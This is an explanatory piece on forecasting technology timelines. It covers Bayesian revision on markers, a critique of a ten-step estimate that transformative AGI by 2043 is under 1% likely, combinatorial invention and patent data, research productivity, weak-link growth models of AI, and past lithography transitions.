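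Order matters because steps take longer in sequence than in parallel. In the robot scenario, all three obstacles could clear in parallel, which took 9.2 years on average. Suppose instead that the insurer won't begin work on its rule until lifting is safe. Those two steps together take ten years on average, while the price still falls in parallel, and the whole scenario takes about 11.3 years. If the price also couldn't fall until the rule was in place, because manufacturers would not build large factories without it, the total would be 15 years.

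Real projects can also return to earlier steps. *Project Management Using GERT Analysis* presents a more general network that allows repeated steps, branches with probabilities and several possible endings. If designing a lifting robot takes three years and testing it takes two, a simple schedule gives five years. But the average is ten years if half of all tests fail and send the engineers back to the start.

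Considering several possible endings also lets the planner allow for a technology never arriving. If there is a one-in-five chance that lifting robots never become safe enough, their arrival has no meaningful average date. The planner can still give the chance that they arrive by 2035 or by 2045, and most forecasts of uncertain technologies are clearer in this form.

The National Academies recommend a related tool, the influence diagram, which shows how decisions and uncertain factors affect one another. Forecasters can use it to map several routes to the same technology and pick signposts along them. But the diagram's accuracy depends on the numbers people put into it, so a detailed diagram can look more reliable than the guesses behind it.

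### Revising the date when a marker appears

These methods produce an estimate before the evidence comes in, and a planner can then use Bayes' theorem to revise it. Suppose care robots become common in 2035 in a fast scenario and in 2050 in a slow one, and the planner gives the fast scenario a 30% chance. The planner's marker is a large manufacturer starting trials in ordinary homes by the end of 2028. This has an 80% chance of happening in the fast scenario and a 40% chance in the slow one.

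Of 100 imagined futures, 30 are fast, and the trials begin in 24 of them. The other 70 are slow, and the trials begin in 28. The trials therefore begin in 52 futures, 24 of which are fast, so seeing them begin raises the chance of the fast scenario from 30% to 46%. If they don't begin, the chance falls to 12.5%, because only 6 of the remaining 48 futures are fast.

The same calculation is quicker with odds, which start at 3 to 7. If the marker appears, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.4, or 2, which makes the odds 6 to 7. If the marker doesn't appear, the ratio is 0.2/0.6, or one third. Not seeing this marker is therefore stronger evidence than seeing it, but planners easily overlook things that fail to happen. Setting a deadline helps because it fixes the date when the marker counts as absent.

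The planner can now calculate how far the date moves by weighting 2035 and 2050 by their probabilities. The average is 2045.5 at the start, 2043.1 if the trials begin and 2048.1 if they don't. If the two scenarios were only five years apart, the trials would move the date by less than a year. The two revised probabilities, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must also average to the original 30% (52% of 46 plus 48% of 12.5). A planner who expects every marker on the list to bring the date forward should therefore already have chosen an earlier date.

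The calculation is easiest to get wrong when a second marker appears. Suppose a rival manufacturer also begins home trials, and the planner again uses 0.8 and 0.4. The odds double to 12 to 7, and the probability of the fast scenario rises to 63%. But if one government grant is paying for both trials, the second was bound to follow the first in either scenario, so the probability should stay at 46%. The planner needs the probability of the second marker in each scenario, given that the first has already appeared. If that is 0.9 in the fast scenario and 0.8 in the slow one, the second trial raises the probability of the fast scenario only to 49%.

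The probabilities in this example are invented. Researchers have tried to measure how informative real questions about AI are, but for most markers planners have to rely on judgement alone.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) treat AGI as a scenario that arrives only if every requirement is met. They wrote the essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI.

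They require that by 2043 AI can do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less, which they take to mean under $25 an hour, and that it is already in use on a large scale. AI that matched human intelligence but cost too much to run widely would not count, even if it advised governments and wrote bestselling books. AI could therefore change society in ways that are hard to reverse well before it met this definition.

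Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divide the path into ten steps and estimate the chance of each by 2043, given the ones before it:

| Step | Probability | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Fast progress, but no known method |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | Many skills take people years of practice, one attempt after another |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | Computers are far less efficient than brains, and chips are near physical limits |
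| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | Basic tasks remain unsolved, though the trend is good |
| Massive growth in chips and power | 46% | The amount needed could be modest or nearly impossible |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | Governments will react to job losses and security risks |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | An advanced AI might advise people to slow down |
| No derailment by war | 70% | An invasion of Taiwan could stop most AI chip production |
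| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | Engineered pandemics become more likely |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | Depressions are rare and might not cause enough delay |

Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.4%. The two software steps together have a 24% chance, and avoiding all five derailments has a 38% chance. The three hardware steps, which cover running costs, robots and chip production, together have only a 4.4% chance, so they account for most of the low result.

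Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base their estimate of AGI's running cost on the human brain, which they think performs between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations per second. They give an 80% chance that AGI will need an amount of computation within a factor of 10,000 of that. On 2023 chips, a system that needed as much computation as a brain might cost about a million dollars an hour to run. That cost would have to fall by a factor of nearly 100,000, but they expect hardware to improve by no more than about 100 times within 15 years. The rest of the reduction would have to come from AGI needing much less computation than a brain.

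Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's case for conditioning is mathematically sound, because the probability that two things both happen is always the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, whether or not the two are independent. They argue that the method also corrects intuition, since people tend to underestimate how much a long list of requirements lowers the total probability.

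They admit, however, that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds". They say it would be unfair if it left out parallel routes or accidentally used unconditional probabilities, but they believe they have avoided both mistakes. For instance, they assume that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, but would also face more risk of war and regulation, which lowers the overall odds.

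It is hard to check whether those adjustments are large enough. If ten steps each have a 60% chance and are independent, all ten succeed 0.6% of the time. But suppose there is an even chance that AI is generally easy, so that each step has a 90% chance, or generally hard, so that each has 30%. Each step on its own still has a 60% chance, yet all ten succeed about 17% of the time. Each success is evidence that AI is easy, so the second step should get 75% if the first succeeds, and the third 84% if the first two do. Using 60% for every step would make the estimate for all ten nearly 30 times too low.

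The steps in the table probably share causes of this sort. An algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person might also need less computation, and AGI could help design chips and robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for some of this help. But the method requires people to imagine that several difficult things have already succeeded and then judge the next one on that assumption. Gordon wrote in 1994 that nobody had proved that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than ordinary ones.

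Multiplying is also valid only if each step is necessary. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are fairly careful about this. They define the steps broadly, and for faster learning they suggest three possible routes: realistic simulations, huge recordings of people at work, and many machines that practise in parallel and share what they learn. But the probability of a broad step has to include every route to it. If three independent routes each had a 20% chance, the chance that at least one works would be 49%, which is above the 40% in the table.

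The effect of a derailment depends on when it happens. A war in 2038 could not prevent AGI that was already in wide use by 2035, and a three-year delay causes a missed deadline only if the other steps would finish close to it. Giving each derailment step a single probability for the whole period leaves out this timing. A model that gave each step a range of dates would count a late war only in scenarios where AGI was not yet in wide use.

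Small errors in the same direction also add up. If the true chance of failure at every step was half what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated, the total probability would be 12%. This partly supports them, because a critic has to disagree a good deal about almost every step to get past 10%. But consistent pessimism could also make their result 30 times too low.

They also have reason to be cautious about optimism. They collected 31 dated predictions about self-driving cars and graded 27 as overoptimistic and the other four as not yet known. This record supports wide uncertainty about algorithms and robots, but it is weaker support for a total probability below 1%, which requires confidence that at least one of the ten steps will fail.

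By late 2026 none of the ten steps had a final answer. AI had become far better at software and mathematics since 2023, but this bears mainly on the algorithms step and less on the faster learning step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attribute AI's success at chess and Go to a computer's ability to play and score millions of games using almost no time or money. Software and mathematics are similar because a computer can quickly run a program or check a formal proof, whereas it can't tell as quickly whether a robot has comforted a frightened patient.

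Factory trials of humanoid robots help in updating the estimate for the robot step, new AI laws the estimate for regulation, and current data on prices and chip supply the estimates for the remaining hardware steps. If the risk of a derailing war were spread evenly over the period, the years that have passed without one would raise the 70% chance of avoiding such a war to about 75%. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the risk to grow as AGI gets closer, so most of it would still lie ahead.

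Progress on software alone doesn't change the total much. If both software steps were certain and everything else stayed the same, the total would be 1.7%. If running costs below $25 an hour were certain too, it would be about 10%. A planner using this table would have more reason to watch running costs than any of the other nine steps, because making that step certain would multiply the total by more than six, while making the algorithms step certain would multiply it by less than two.

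## Why combining technologies can speed change or delay it

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that each technology AGI requires lowers the chance of AGI arriving by 2043, whereas Diana expects converging technologies to speed each other up. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a growing stock of technologies gives inventors more to combine, but any particular combination is possible only once all its parts exist.

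### Building new technologies from old ones

The economist W. Brian Arthur argues that inventors make new technologies by combining existing ones. "New technologies are never created from nothing," he and Wolfgang Polak wrote in 2006, as quoted in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014). In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), the economist Charles Jones gives the example of Gutenberg's printing press, which combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metalworking and a wine press. Each new technology can in turn become a component of later ones.

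Three components allow four combinations of two or more: AB, AC, BC and ABC. In general, *n* components allow 2<sup>*n*</sup> − *n* − 1. Each component is either included or left out, which gives 2<sup>*n*</sup> possibilities, and the formula subtracts the *n* single components and the empty set. Ten components allow 1,013 combinations and 20 allow 1,048,555, more than 1,000 times as many.

Arthur suspected that combining technologies explains why invention has accelerated since the industrial revolution, according to *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014). But the number of possible combinations includes useless ones. Jones recounts that when the economist Paul Romer presented similar calculations at a seminar, George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most combinations weren't like chicken ice cream.

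### A long plateau and then an explosion

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study a formula for how the number of objects grows under this theory. In its simplest version, if *M* objects exist now, the number at the next step is

*M*(1 − μ) + α(2<sup>*M*</sup> − *M* − 1)

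Here μ is the share of objects that become obsolete at each step, and α is the share of possible combinations that inventors turn into new objects. If inventors make every possible combination and nothing becomes obsolete, 2 objects become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10³⁸.

When inventors realise only 1% of combinations, the number of objects barely grows at first. Two objects allow a single combination, so the third object takes roughly 50 steps to appear. Three objects allow four combinations, so the fourth takes only about 15 steps, and the fifth takes about six. Each new object at least doubles the number of combinations, so the waits shrink quickly and the number of objects explodes after 85 steps. If inventors realise only 0.01% of combinations, it explodes after 7,800 steps.

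Some changes to the assumptions change when the explosion happens without preventing it. If each extra component makes a combination ten times less likely to succeed, the explosion comes after 18 steps instead of five. If each makes success 100 times less likely, it comes after 144. Allowing only pairs slows the first sequence to 2, 3, 6, 21 and 231, which is still much faster than exponential growth. Obsolescence can prevent the explosion entirely. In the 1% example, it never happens if 1% of objects become obsolete at each step, because objects disappear faster than inventors replace them. If 0.4% become obsolete, the explosion comes after 167 steps.

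Cortês and colleagues also consider a version in which inventors can improve a single object without combining it with anything. The plateau then becomes a period of steady exponential growth, and in one example the explosion begins at about step 210. The earlier curve shows no sign of it, and they conclude that the timing is essentially impossible to predict until the explosion is under way. If they are right, a planner can't take a smooth past trend as a sign that convergence is still far off.

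Cortês and colleagues' conclusion depends on assuming that inventors can try a fixed share of all possible combinations, however many there are. If that share is 1%, inventors try about 10,000 combinations per step with 20 objects and about 11 billion with 40. They mention that the number of inventors might limit how much people can generate and test, but leave a version with that limit for later work.

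### The limit on developing ideas

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), Martin Weitzman compares invention to an agricultural research station that cross-pollinates existing plants to breed better ones. New ideas come from reconfiguring old ones, so knowledge builds on itself. Weitzman concludes that people's ability to turn an abundance of potential ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth much more than their ability to think of new ones.

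Suppose a country's inventors can test 1,000 combinations a year and one in 100 works. With ten components, they need about a year to test every combination. With 20, they need more than 1,000 years. Either way, they add about ten inventions a year, so the number of inventions grows steadily even though the number of possible combinations doubles with each added component. To speed things up, the country needs more testing capacity or a better way to choose what to test, and an extra component matters only if it helps with one of these.

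Jones examines what happens when people use only the best combination they have found. If very good combinations are rare in the way that very tall people are rare, the quality of the best one found rises much more slowly than the number of tests. With an exponential distribution, for example, the best of 1,048,555 combinations is only about twice as good as the best of 1,013. If extreme successes are much more common, as in a Pareto distribution with an exponent of two, it might be about 32 times as good. A planner who knows how many combinations are possible therefore knows very little about how much better the best one will be.

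*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) notes that ageing can also prevent an explosion in some combination models, where growth stays finite because inventors use older technologies less and less. Ageing may not limit growth much in practice. Jones cites a study by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas which found that more than 80% of technologies ever developed still appear in new American patents.

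### Two centuries of patents

Youn and colleagues used American patents from 1790 to 2010 to test the idea that inventions are combinations of technologies. The patent office gives each patent one or more codes for the technologies that make it new. One code, for instance, covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring and testing. There were about 161,000 codes, grouped into 474 classes. When the office introduces a code, it also reclassifies older patents, so the codes are comparable across the whole period.

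Of all patents, 77% had at least two codes. Nearly half of 19th-century patents had only one, but that share fell to about 12% by the end of the period. Until about 1870, patents, codes and combinations of codes all grew at similar rates. New codes then appeared much more slowly, while patents and new combinations kept growing together. About 60% of patents introduced a new combination and the rest reused an existing one, a split that stayed roughly constant for almost two centuries.

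These results support Arthur's claim that inventors mostly recombine what exists, but they don't show the explosion that the adjacent-possible equation produces. The number of possible combinations far exceeded the number patented, and the gap widened over time. New combinations grew in step with patents, as one would expect from Weitzman's limit, although each patent can add at most one combination, so the two could not have diverged much. The ratio of new combinations to patents also may not have been constant. Jones reports that Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas found that the share of patents with a novel combination rose from 50% in the 1800s to more than 75% in recent decades.

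Youn and colleagues also measured how far apart the combined technologies were. They called a patent narrow if all its codes came from one class and broad if they came from several. Before 1930, about half of patents with more than one code were narrow. That share fell to about 30% in the decades after the Second World War, then rose from around 1970, returning to about 50% by the end of the period. If computers had been helping inventors combine more distant fields over those 40 years, one would expect narrow patents to have become less common.

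The broad share is an imperfect measure because combinations within one class can also matter enormously. In the patent on recombinant DNA, for example, 20 of the 24 codes came from the same class. The data also end in 2010, before most of the recent progress in AI. But of all the evidence on combination, the broad share comes closest to a marker of convergence, and it was falling.

### The World Economic Forum's framework

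The World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence Report* (2025), written with the consultancy Capgemini, builds on Arthur's work and presents a three-stage framework, which Jurgens and Bheemaiah explain in *Rhythms of innovation*, an article for the Forum. In the first stage, combination, distinct technologies fuse into hybrid solutions. In the second, convergence, these become unified systems that cross industry boundaries. In the third, compounding, the systems build on each other and speed up further innovation. The article lists eight fields as ready to combine: AI, quantum computing, advanced materials, bioengineering, robotics, spatial computing, decentralised computing and new energy technologies.

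The Forum's evidence came from a community of experts, case studies and a Capgemini survey of 2,000 senior executives in 18 countries. These sources can show which combinations companies find promising, but they are less suited to showing that technologies now converge faster than before, because that requires a comparison with earlier periods. Case studies of successful combinations also leave out the ones that failed.

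The patent study by Youn and colleagues distinguishes new combinations of technologies from reused ones, and broad combinations from narrow ones. It does not describe the three-stage pathway that Jurgens and Bheemaiah credit it with revealing. It also found that narrow patents became more common after 1970, which is some evidence against the claim that fields are merging.

Planners can still use the framework as a checklist for effects between fields that separate forecasts would miss. But eight fields allow 247 combinations of two or more, including 28 pairs, so a planner making a claim about timing has to name the combination and explain how each field in it would affect the others.

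### Waiting for the slowest part

A scenario that needs a specific combination of technologies depends on the last one to be ready. With ten independent parts instead of three, the average wait in the earlier five-year example rises to 14.6 years, but if any one of ten routes would do, the average falls to six months. Extra technologies therefore bring forward a broad scenario, such as "something relieves the carer shortage", but delay a specific one, such as a robot that needs ten new technologies to work together. Complex products can need far more than ten. Jones notes that the machines that print computer chips combine inputs from 5,000 suppliers.

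Planners can easily mistake one effect for the other. After reading that eight fields are all advancing, they may expect every scenario to arrive sooner, even though this is weak evidence about a scenario that depends on the slowest field.

### More research for the same progress

Even when inventors have plenty to combine, useful ideas may become harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. The density of computer chips doubled about every two years for decades, but each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper's 2017 version estimates that research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year in chips and by around 5% in seeds and in medicine. Across the American economy, research effort had risen by a factor of 23 since the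 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell across the whole economy as well as within individual fields. The whole-economy figure matters most for the argument about combination because it suggests that new fields did not fully make up for diminishing returns in old ones.

The trend in computing power, which Diana used as a marker, looked steady only because the industry kept adding researchers. If their number had stopped growing and their productivity had kept falling by 6.8% a year, the rate of progress would have halved in about ten years. It might have fallen more slowly, since Bloom and colleagues suspect that rapid growth in research effort causes some of the decline in productivity. A planner who uses computing power as a marker should therefore track research effort as well as the trend it supports.

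*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) disputes the explanation. It links American firms' patents to their research spending and sales from 1977 to 2021, and includes the smaller firms that studies of listed companies miss. Patents per dollar of research rose. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10% more on research tended to get about 2.6% more patents, and by the 2010s the figure was 4.8%. Patents were also still associated with faster growth in sales per worker, but the growth that patents did not explain fell, especially after 2002.

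*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) similarly reports that research in manufacturing became more effective at raising productivity between 1976 and 2018, but that rivals' inventions made the results obsolete sooner.

Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, and their results do not establish what caused the slowdown. They agree with Bloom and colleagues that research spending has grown much faster than productivity, but disagree about where the extra effort goes. A planner should watch the number and quality of researchers if ideas are harder to find, but pay more attention to regulation, competition and how quickly firms adopt what already exists if ideas are plentiful and something else holds growth back.

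### Weak links

Partial automation can disappoint for a similar reason. The economist Michael Kremer developed a theory of weak links partly in response to the *Challenger* disaster, in which leaking rubber seals destroyed a space shuttle whose other parts worked. Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the idea to AI in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They ask how much output would rise if machines could do some tasks in unlimited quantity while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share *s* of the economy, output is multiplied by

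(1/(1 − *s*))<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below one, every task is essential, and the lower σ is, the more the unautomated tasks limit output. The table shows how much the answer depends on σ.

| Tasks automated without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1% more output | 2% more | 6% more |
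| All cognitive work (one third) | 19% more | 50% more | 3.4 times as much |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 times as much | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for their main results. At that value, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by 19%. This calculation leaves out what the displaced workers do next. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, the gain would be about 78%, which is four times as large but still modest for unlimited cognitive work.

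A desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year, according to Conversable Economist's summary of Jones's work, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Jones and Tonetti estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, the private economy would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth, even if machines had still improved as they did at the tasks they already performed. With a σ of 0.1, the loss falls to 57%. On either estimate, most of the gain came from giving machines more kinds of work. The estimates depend on data that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic", because they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when.

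They then simulate the future, letting automation speed up research, which speeds up automation. If AI follows past patterns, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones raised the 2040 figure to 13% in slides for a talk in May 2026, five weeks after that version of the paper. Because the estimates can change this much in a few weeks, they are more useful for comparing scenarios than for predicting when they will arrive.

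Weak links delay benefits more than harms, because large economic gains require clearing almost every obstacle, while a disaster may need only one capability. In the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that breaking one link can be enough to do great damage, for example if someone uses AI to hack the financial system.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to these bottlenecks. A blogger's reply to Jones, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), accepts that weak links exist but denies that they will involve human labour for much longer. The blogger expects general-purpose robots to match a typical worker by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. After that, energy and other physical limits would become the weak links. Jones and Tonetti think people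 will keep doing some tasks for decades, such as rewiring an old building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. A planner could learn which side is right from robots' ability to do that kind of work in ordinary buildings, but not from better chatbots.

### Whether AI widens the search

If the main limit is the capacity to develop ideas, AI might loosen it directly. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2018) connects AI to recombinant growth, suggesting that AI could help researchers find useful combinations among many possible ones. Jurgens and Bheemaiah give examples that fit this idea, such as AI that helps design battery materials and predict how proteins fold. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth eventually accelerates because research is automated.

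How much AI speeds up research depends on the rest of the research process. Suppose a laboratory takes four years to find a promising battery material and six years to test it. If AI makes the search instant, the total falls from ten years to six, so the laboratory works less than twice as fast. The gain is larger if AI also picks better candidates. If one candidate in ten used to pass the tests and now one in two does, the laboratory needs an average of two tests per success instead of ten. In mathematics and software, where a computer can do much of the checking, AI can speed up both the search and the testing.

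Fort and colleagues' results suggest another limit. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, adding huge numbers of AI researchers is exactly what the economy needs. If the constraint lies elsewhere, those researchers could produce many more ideas with little effect on growth. This reasoning holds, but it isn't an independent check on Fort and colleagues' findings, because their co-author Goldschlag works at the group.

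### Markers of real convergence

Falling battery prices and rising AI scores would look much the same whether or not batteries and AI were helping each other, so two improving trends provide very little evidence of convergence. Better evidence would be one technology becoming more useful because another has improved.

Planners can look for cases where only one of the combined technologies has changed. If a care robot with the same motors and sensors can do more tasks after a software update, progress in AI is making robots more useful. If agencies buy more robots when batteries get cheaper, robots and batteries are probably complements, although the planner should first check that no subsidy arrived at the same time.

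Repeated use of a combination is a stronger sign of change than its novelty. Youn and colleagues found that about 60% of patents contain a new combination, so one more new combination is almost no help to a planner. A combination is better evidence when several unrelated firms adopt it, and better still if it joins distant fields and the overall share of broad patents is rising. For AI-assisted research, successes per physical test are a better marker than the number of candidates, because AI can produce candidates far faster than laboratories can test them.

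The most useful sign of when a specific scenario will arrive is usually the progress of its slowest part. The home-care agency could record how many minutes of human help each hour of robot care requires. If the figure stays at 40 minutes, an hour of robot care will cost at least two thirds as much as an hour of a carer's time, even if the robots are free.

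## What past technology transitions show about obstacles

A scenario that depends on its slowest part can be years away even when its central technology already works. *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016) examines this problem in machines that print computer chips. Manufacturers launched ten new generations between 1972 and 2009. Each could print finer circuits than the market-leading machines of its time, and chipmakers knew about each one and wanted finer circuits. Yet two of the ten overtook their predecessors within two years, two took 11 years, and three never did.

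Differences in demand can't easily explain this spread. How fine a circuit a machine can print explains 88% of the variation in machine prices, so buyers cared about much the same thing throughout. Makers of memory chips and microprocessors, who gain most from finer circuits, also consistently made 60% to 75% of the chip industry's capital investments from 1981 to 1998.

### What the machines need in order to work

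In the printing process, called lithography, light shines through a patterned plate (the mask) onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical (the resist). The light changes the resist so that the chipmaker can remove parts of it and etch the circuit underneath. The machine includes the light source and lens, but the chipmaker also needs suitable masks and resists, which are the machine's complements.

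The size of the smallest feature a machine can print is

*k*₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) depends largely on the size of the lens, and *k*₁ depends mainly on the mask and the resist. Most new generations used a shorter wavelength, which allows finer circuits only if there are a mask and a resist that work at that wavelength.

Adner and Kapoor explain the speed of each transition by how much work the new technology's complements still need and how much the old technology can still improve. Planners would list the first as an obstacle, but they can easily miss that the second is one too, because it lies outside the new technology. Better petrol engines, for example, delay electric cars.

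To measure problems with complements, Adner and Kapoor counted articles in the trade journal *Solid State Technology* about mask and resist difficulties for each generation, up to five years after its launch. They rated a generation's obstacles as high if it had more than the average of 4.6 articles. To measure how much the old technology could still improve, they compared its best machine in the year the rival was launched with the best one sold afterwards. They also interviewed 32 industry experts, who agreed with their obstacle ratings.

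The table shows the four combinations, using figures from a 2011 draft of the article. The years run from a generation's first sale until its annual market share passed the old leader's.

| Obstacles in complements | Room to improve the old technology | Name of the pattern | Years to overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Creative destruction | 2, 2, 4 and 5 |
| Low | High | Robust coexistence | 7 |
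| High | Low | Resilience illusion | Never (two generations) |
| High | High | Robust resilience | 11, 11 and never |

When both variables were low, the average was about three years. The one case of coexistence shows the effect of the old technology by itself. In 1985 Nikon launched a machine that used 365-nanometre light and needed only small changes to masks and resists. Its competitor Canon instead put larger lenses into the older type of machine, which kept improving for six years. The new type overtook it in 1991. (That is six years by subtraction, although the draft counts seven, so the figures are probably good to within a year.)

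The "resilience illusion" did not follow the pattern Adner and Kapoor had predicted, a long delay and then a rapid takeover once the complements were ready. Electron-beam machines went on sale in 1976 and X-ray machines in 1978, but their complements were still not ready when another new machine, which needed no difficult complements, took the market from both. A planner who watched only the obstacles to X-ray machines would have missed the technology that ended the old technology's lead.

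The draft also compares new machines with older types that still had at least a tenth of the market. When obstacles were high but the old technology had little room left to improve, the new one took five, seven or eight years. *In with the New?*, an account of the research from Adner's institution, the Tuck School of Business, also describes an intermediate pace when only one of these two factors was high.

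### Watching one obstacle clear

The generation that used 248-nanometre light went on sale in 1988 and took 11 years to dominate. It needed a new laser, a new lens material and quartz masks instead of ordinary glass ones. The hardest problem was the resist, because existing resists absorbed too little of the new light to react properly. Chemists had to develop a type that amplified the reaction without spreading it to neighbouring molecules.

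Meanwhile, a new kind of mask helped the older 365-nanometre machines print features of 350 nanometres instead of 500, an improvement of 30%. With the same lens and the same *k*₁, switching to 248-nanometre light improves resolution by 32%. The new mask therefore improved resolution nearly as much as the shorter wavelength would have, and chipmakers could keep their old machines.

Adner and Kapoor tracked the resist problem by counting papers about it at the industry's annual conference. The first appeared in 1984, four years before the machine went on sale. The count peaked in 1994, six years after the launch, then dropped sharply as sales of the machines took off. Adner and Kapoor read the decline as a sign that researchers had overcome the main difficulties.

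This is close to what a planner wants from a marker. Anyone could have counted the papers, and until 1994 the rising count was a good reason not to expect a takeover soon, even though the machine had been on sale for years. But nobody can recognise a peak in the year it happens, and a planner who waited for two lower counts would have acted in about 1996, some three years before the new machines dominated. Sales were also starting to climb by then, so the paper count may have added little to the sales figures.

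A falling count is also ambiguous, because researchers stop writing about a problem when they give up on it as well as when they solve it. If both are equally likely to produce a decline, the likelihood ratio is one and the decline does not help tell them apart. The planner would need a second sign, such as chipmakers ordering the new resist in bulk. It is also unclear how often the pattern holds. The draft plots it for only one of ten generations, and the chart is not in the main text of the 2016 article.

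Adner and Kapoor argue that their approach is better at showing when a technology will *not* take over than at predicting when it will. Their example is the hydrogen fuel cell car. If a network of hydrogen stations will take decades to build, it makes little difference whether the fuel cell needs four or eight more years of development. A planner can use the slowest complement, here the hydrogen stations, to set an earliest plausible date, but not a latest one.

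### How much ten cases can support

The study covers one industry, and only one of its ten cases fits the coexistence pattern. Adner and Kapoor expect other markets to behave somewhat differently. Chipmaking had few competing standards, stable customers and little change in what buyers wanted. This leaves fewer other factors that could explain the results, but it also makes the market unusual.

A more serious problem for forecasting is that Adner and Kapoor measured in hindsight how much the old technology could still improve. In 1988 nobody could have known how far the 365-nanometre machines would improve. Adner and Kapoor reply that their interviewees all agreed on which bottlenecks limited each generation, but the interviewees were also looking back. The industry's forecasts at the time were much less reliable. Its 1991 roadmap put the limit of the 248-nanometre machines at features of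 250 nanometres, but by 2001 they were printing features of 130 nanometres.

Work on a new technology's obstacles can also improve the old technology. Lens research for a planned 157-nanometre generation produced better lenses for the 193-nanometre machines that generation was supposed to replace, and the 157-nanometre generation was never widely adopted. A planner who treats the obstacle and the old technology's improvement as independent could therefore predict too early a takeover.

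### Moore's Law as a target

The 1991 roadmap was wrong about the 248-nanometre machines partly because of how the industry responded to a delay. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. He later changed the doubling time to two years. According to Adner and Kapoor, hundreds of firms came to use this forecast, known as Moore's Law, to coordinate their work. A chipmaker designing its next product had to assume that finer circuits would be available by a certain date, and its suppliers knew they had to be ready by then.

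From the 1990s the industry wrote these expectations into shared roadmaps. In the 1991 edition, it assumed 193-nanometre machines would take over in 1996. When resist problems held them back, firms moved research money into the older 248-nanometre machines to keep up with Moore's Law. The 1997 roadmap lowered the expected limit of those older machines to 150 nanometres by 1999, and the 1999 roadmap lowered it to 130 nanometres by 2001. The industry met the 130-nanometre target on time.

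The roadmaps influenced the progress they forecast. When progress fell short of Moore's Law, firms spent more to catch up, which helped the prediction come true. The predicted limit of 250 nanometres had the opposite effect, because firms that needed to go further worked to get past it. Sarma and colleagues list the influence of forecasts on what they predict among the limitations of AGI forecasting.

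It is hard to say how much difference the target made, because there was no chip industry without a Moore's Law to compare with, and better chips were profitable anyway. The record of shifting budgets is good evidence that the target influenced which machines firms improved, but weaker evidence that it made chips improve faster overall.

The target also did not make individual technologies arrive on time. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, *What makes emerging technologies click*, Kapoor recalled that the roadmaps expected new generations to reach the mainstream in three to five years. More often than not they took twice as long, and many never arrived. The overall trend stayed on schedule because firms could switch between technologies. A planner can therefore have good reason to trust a trend in chip density while knowing little about which machine will make it possible.

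Keeping chip density on trend also took more and more researchers. A planner can identify other trends that depend on sustained effort by checking what happened the last time progress fell behind. If funders changed their budgets to restore the pace, the trend's steadiness reflects a commitment as well as a technical regularity, and the planner should watch for signs that the commitment is weakening.

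### Extreme ultraviolet as a later test

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography came into use after the period the study covers. It uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of the wavelength used by the machines before it. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The masks have to reflect light rather than let it through, and chipmakers also needed new resists. The old technology still had plenty of room to improve, as chipmakers showed by splitting one dense pattern across several exposures.

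Both variables were high, so Adner and Kapoor's framework implies that the transition should have been slow, and it was. The Dutch company ASML shipped its first pre-production EUV machines in 2010, but chipmakers did not begin mass production with EUV until about 2019.

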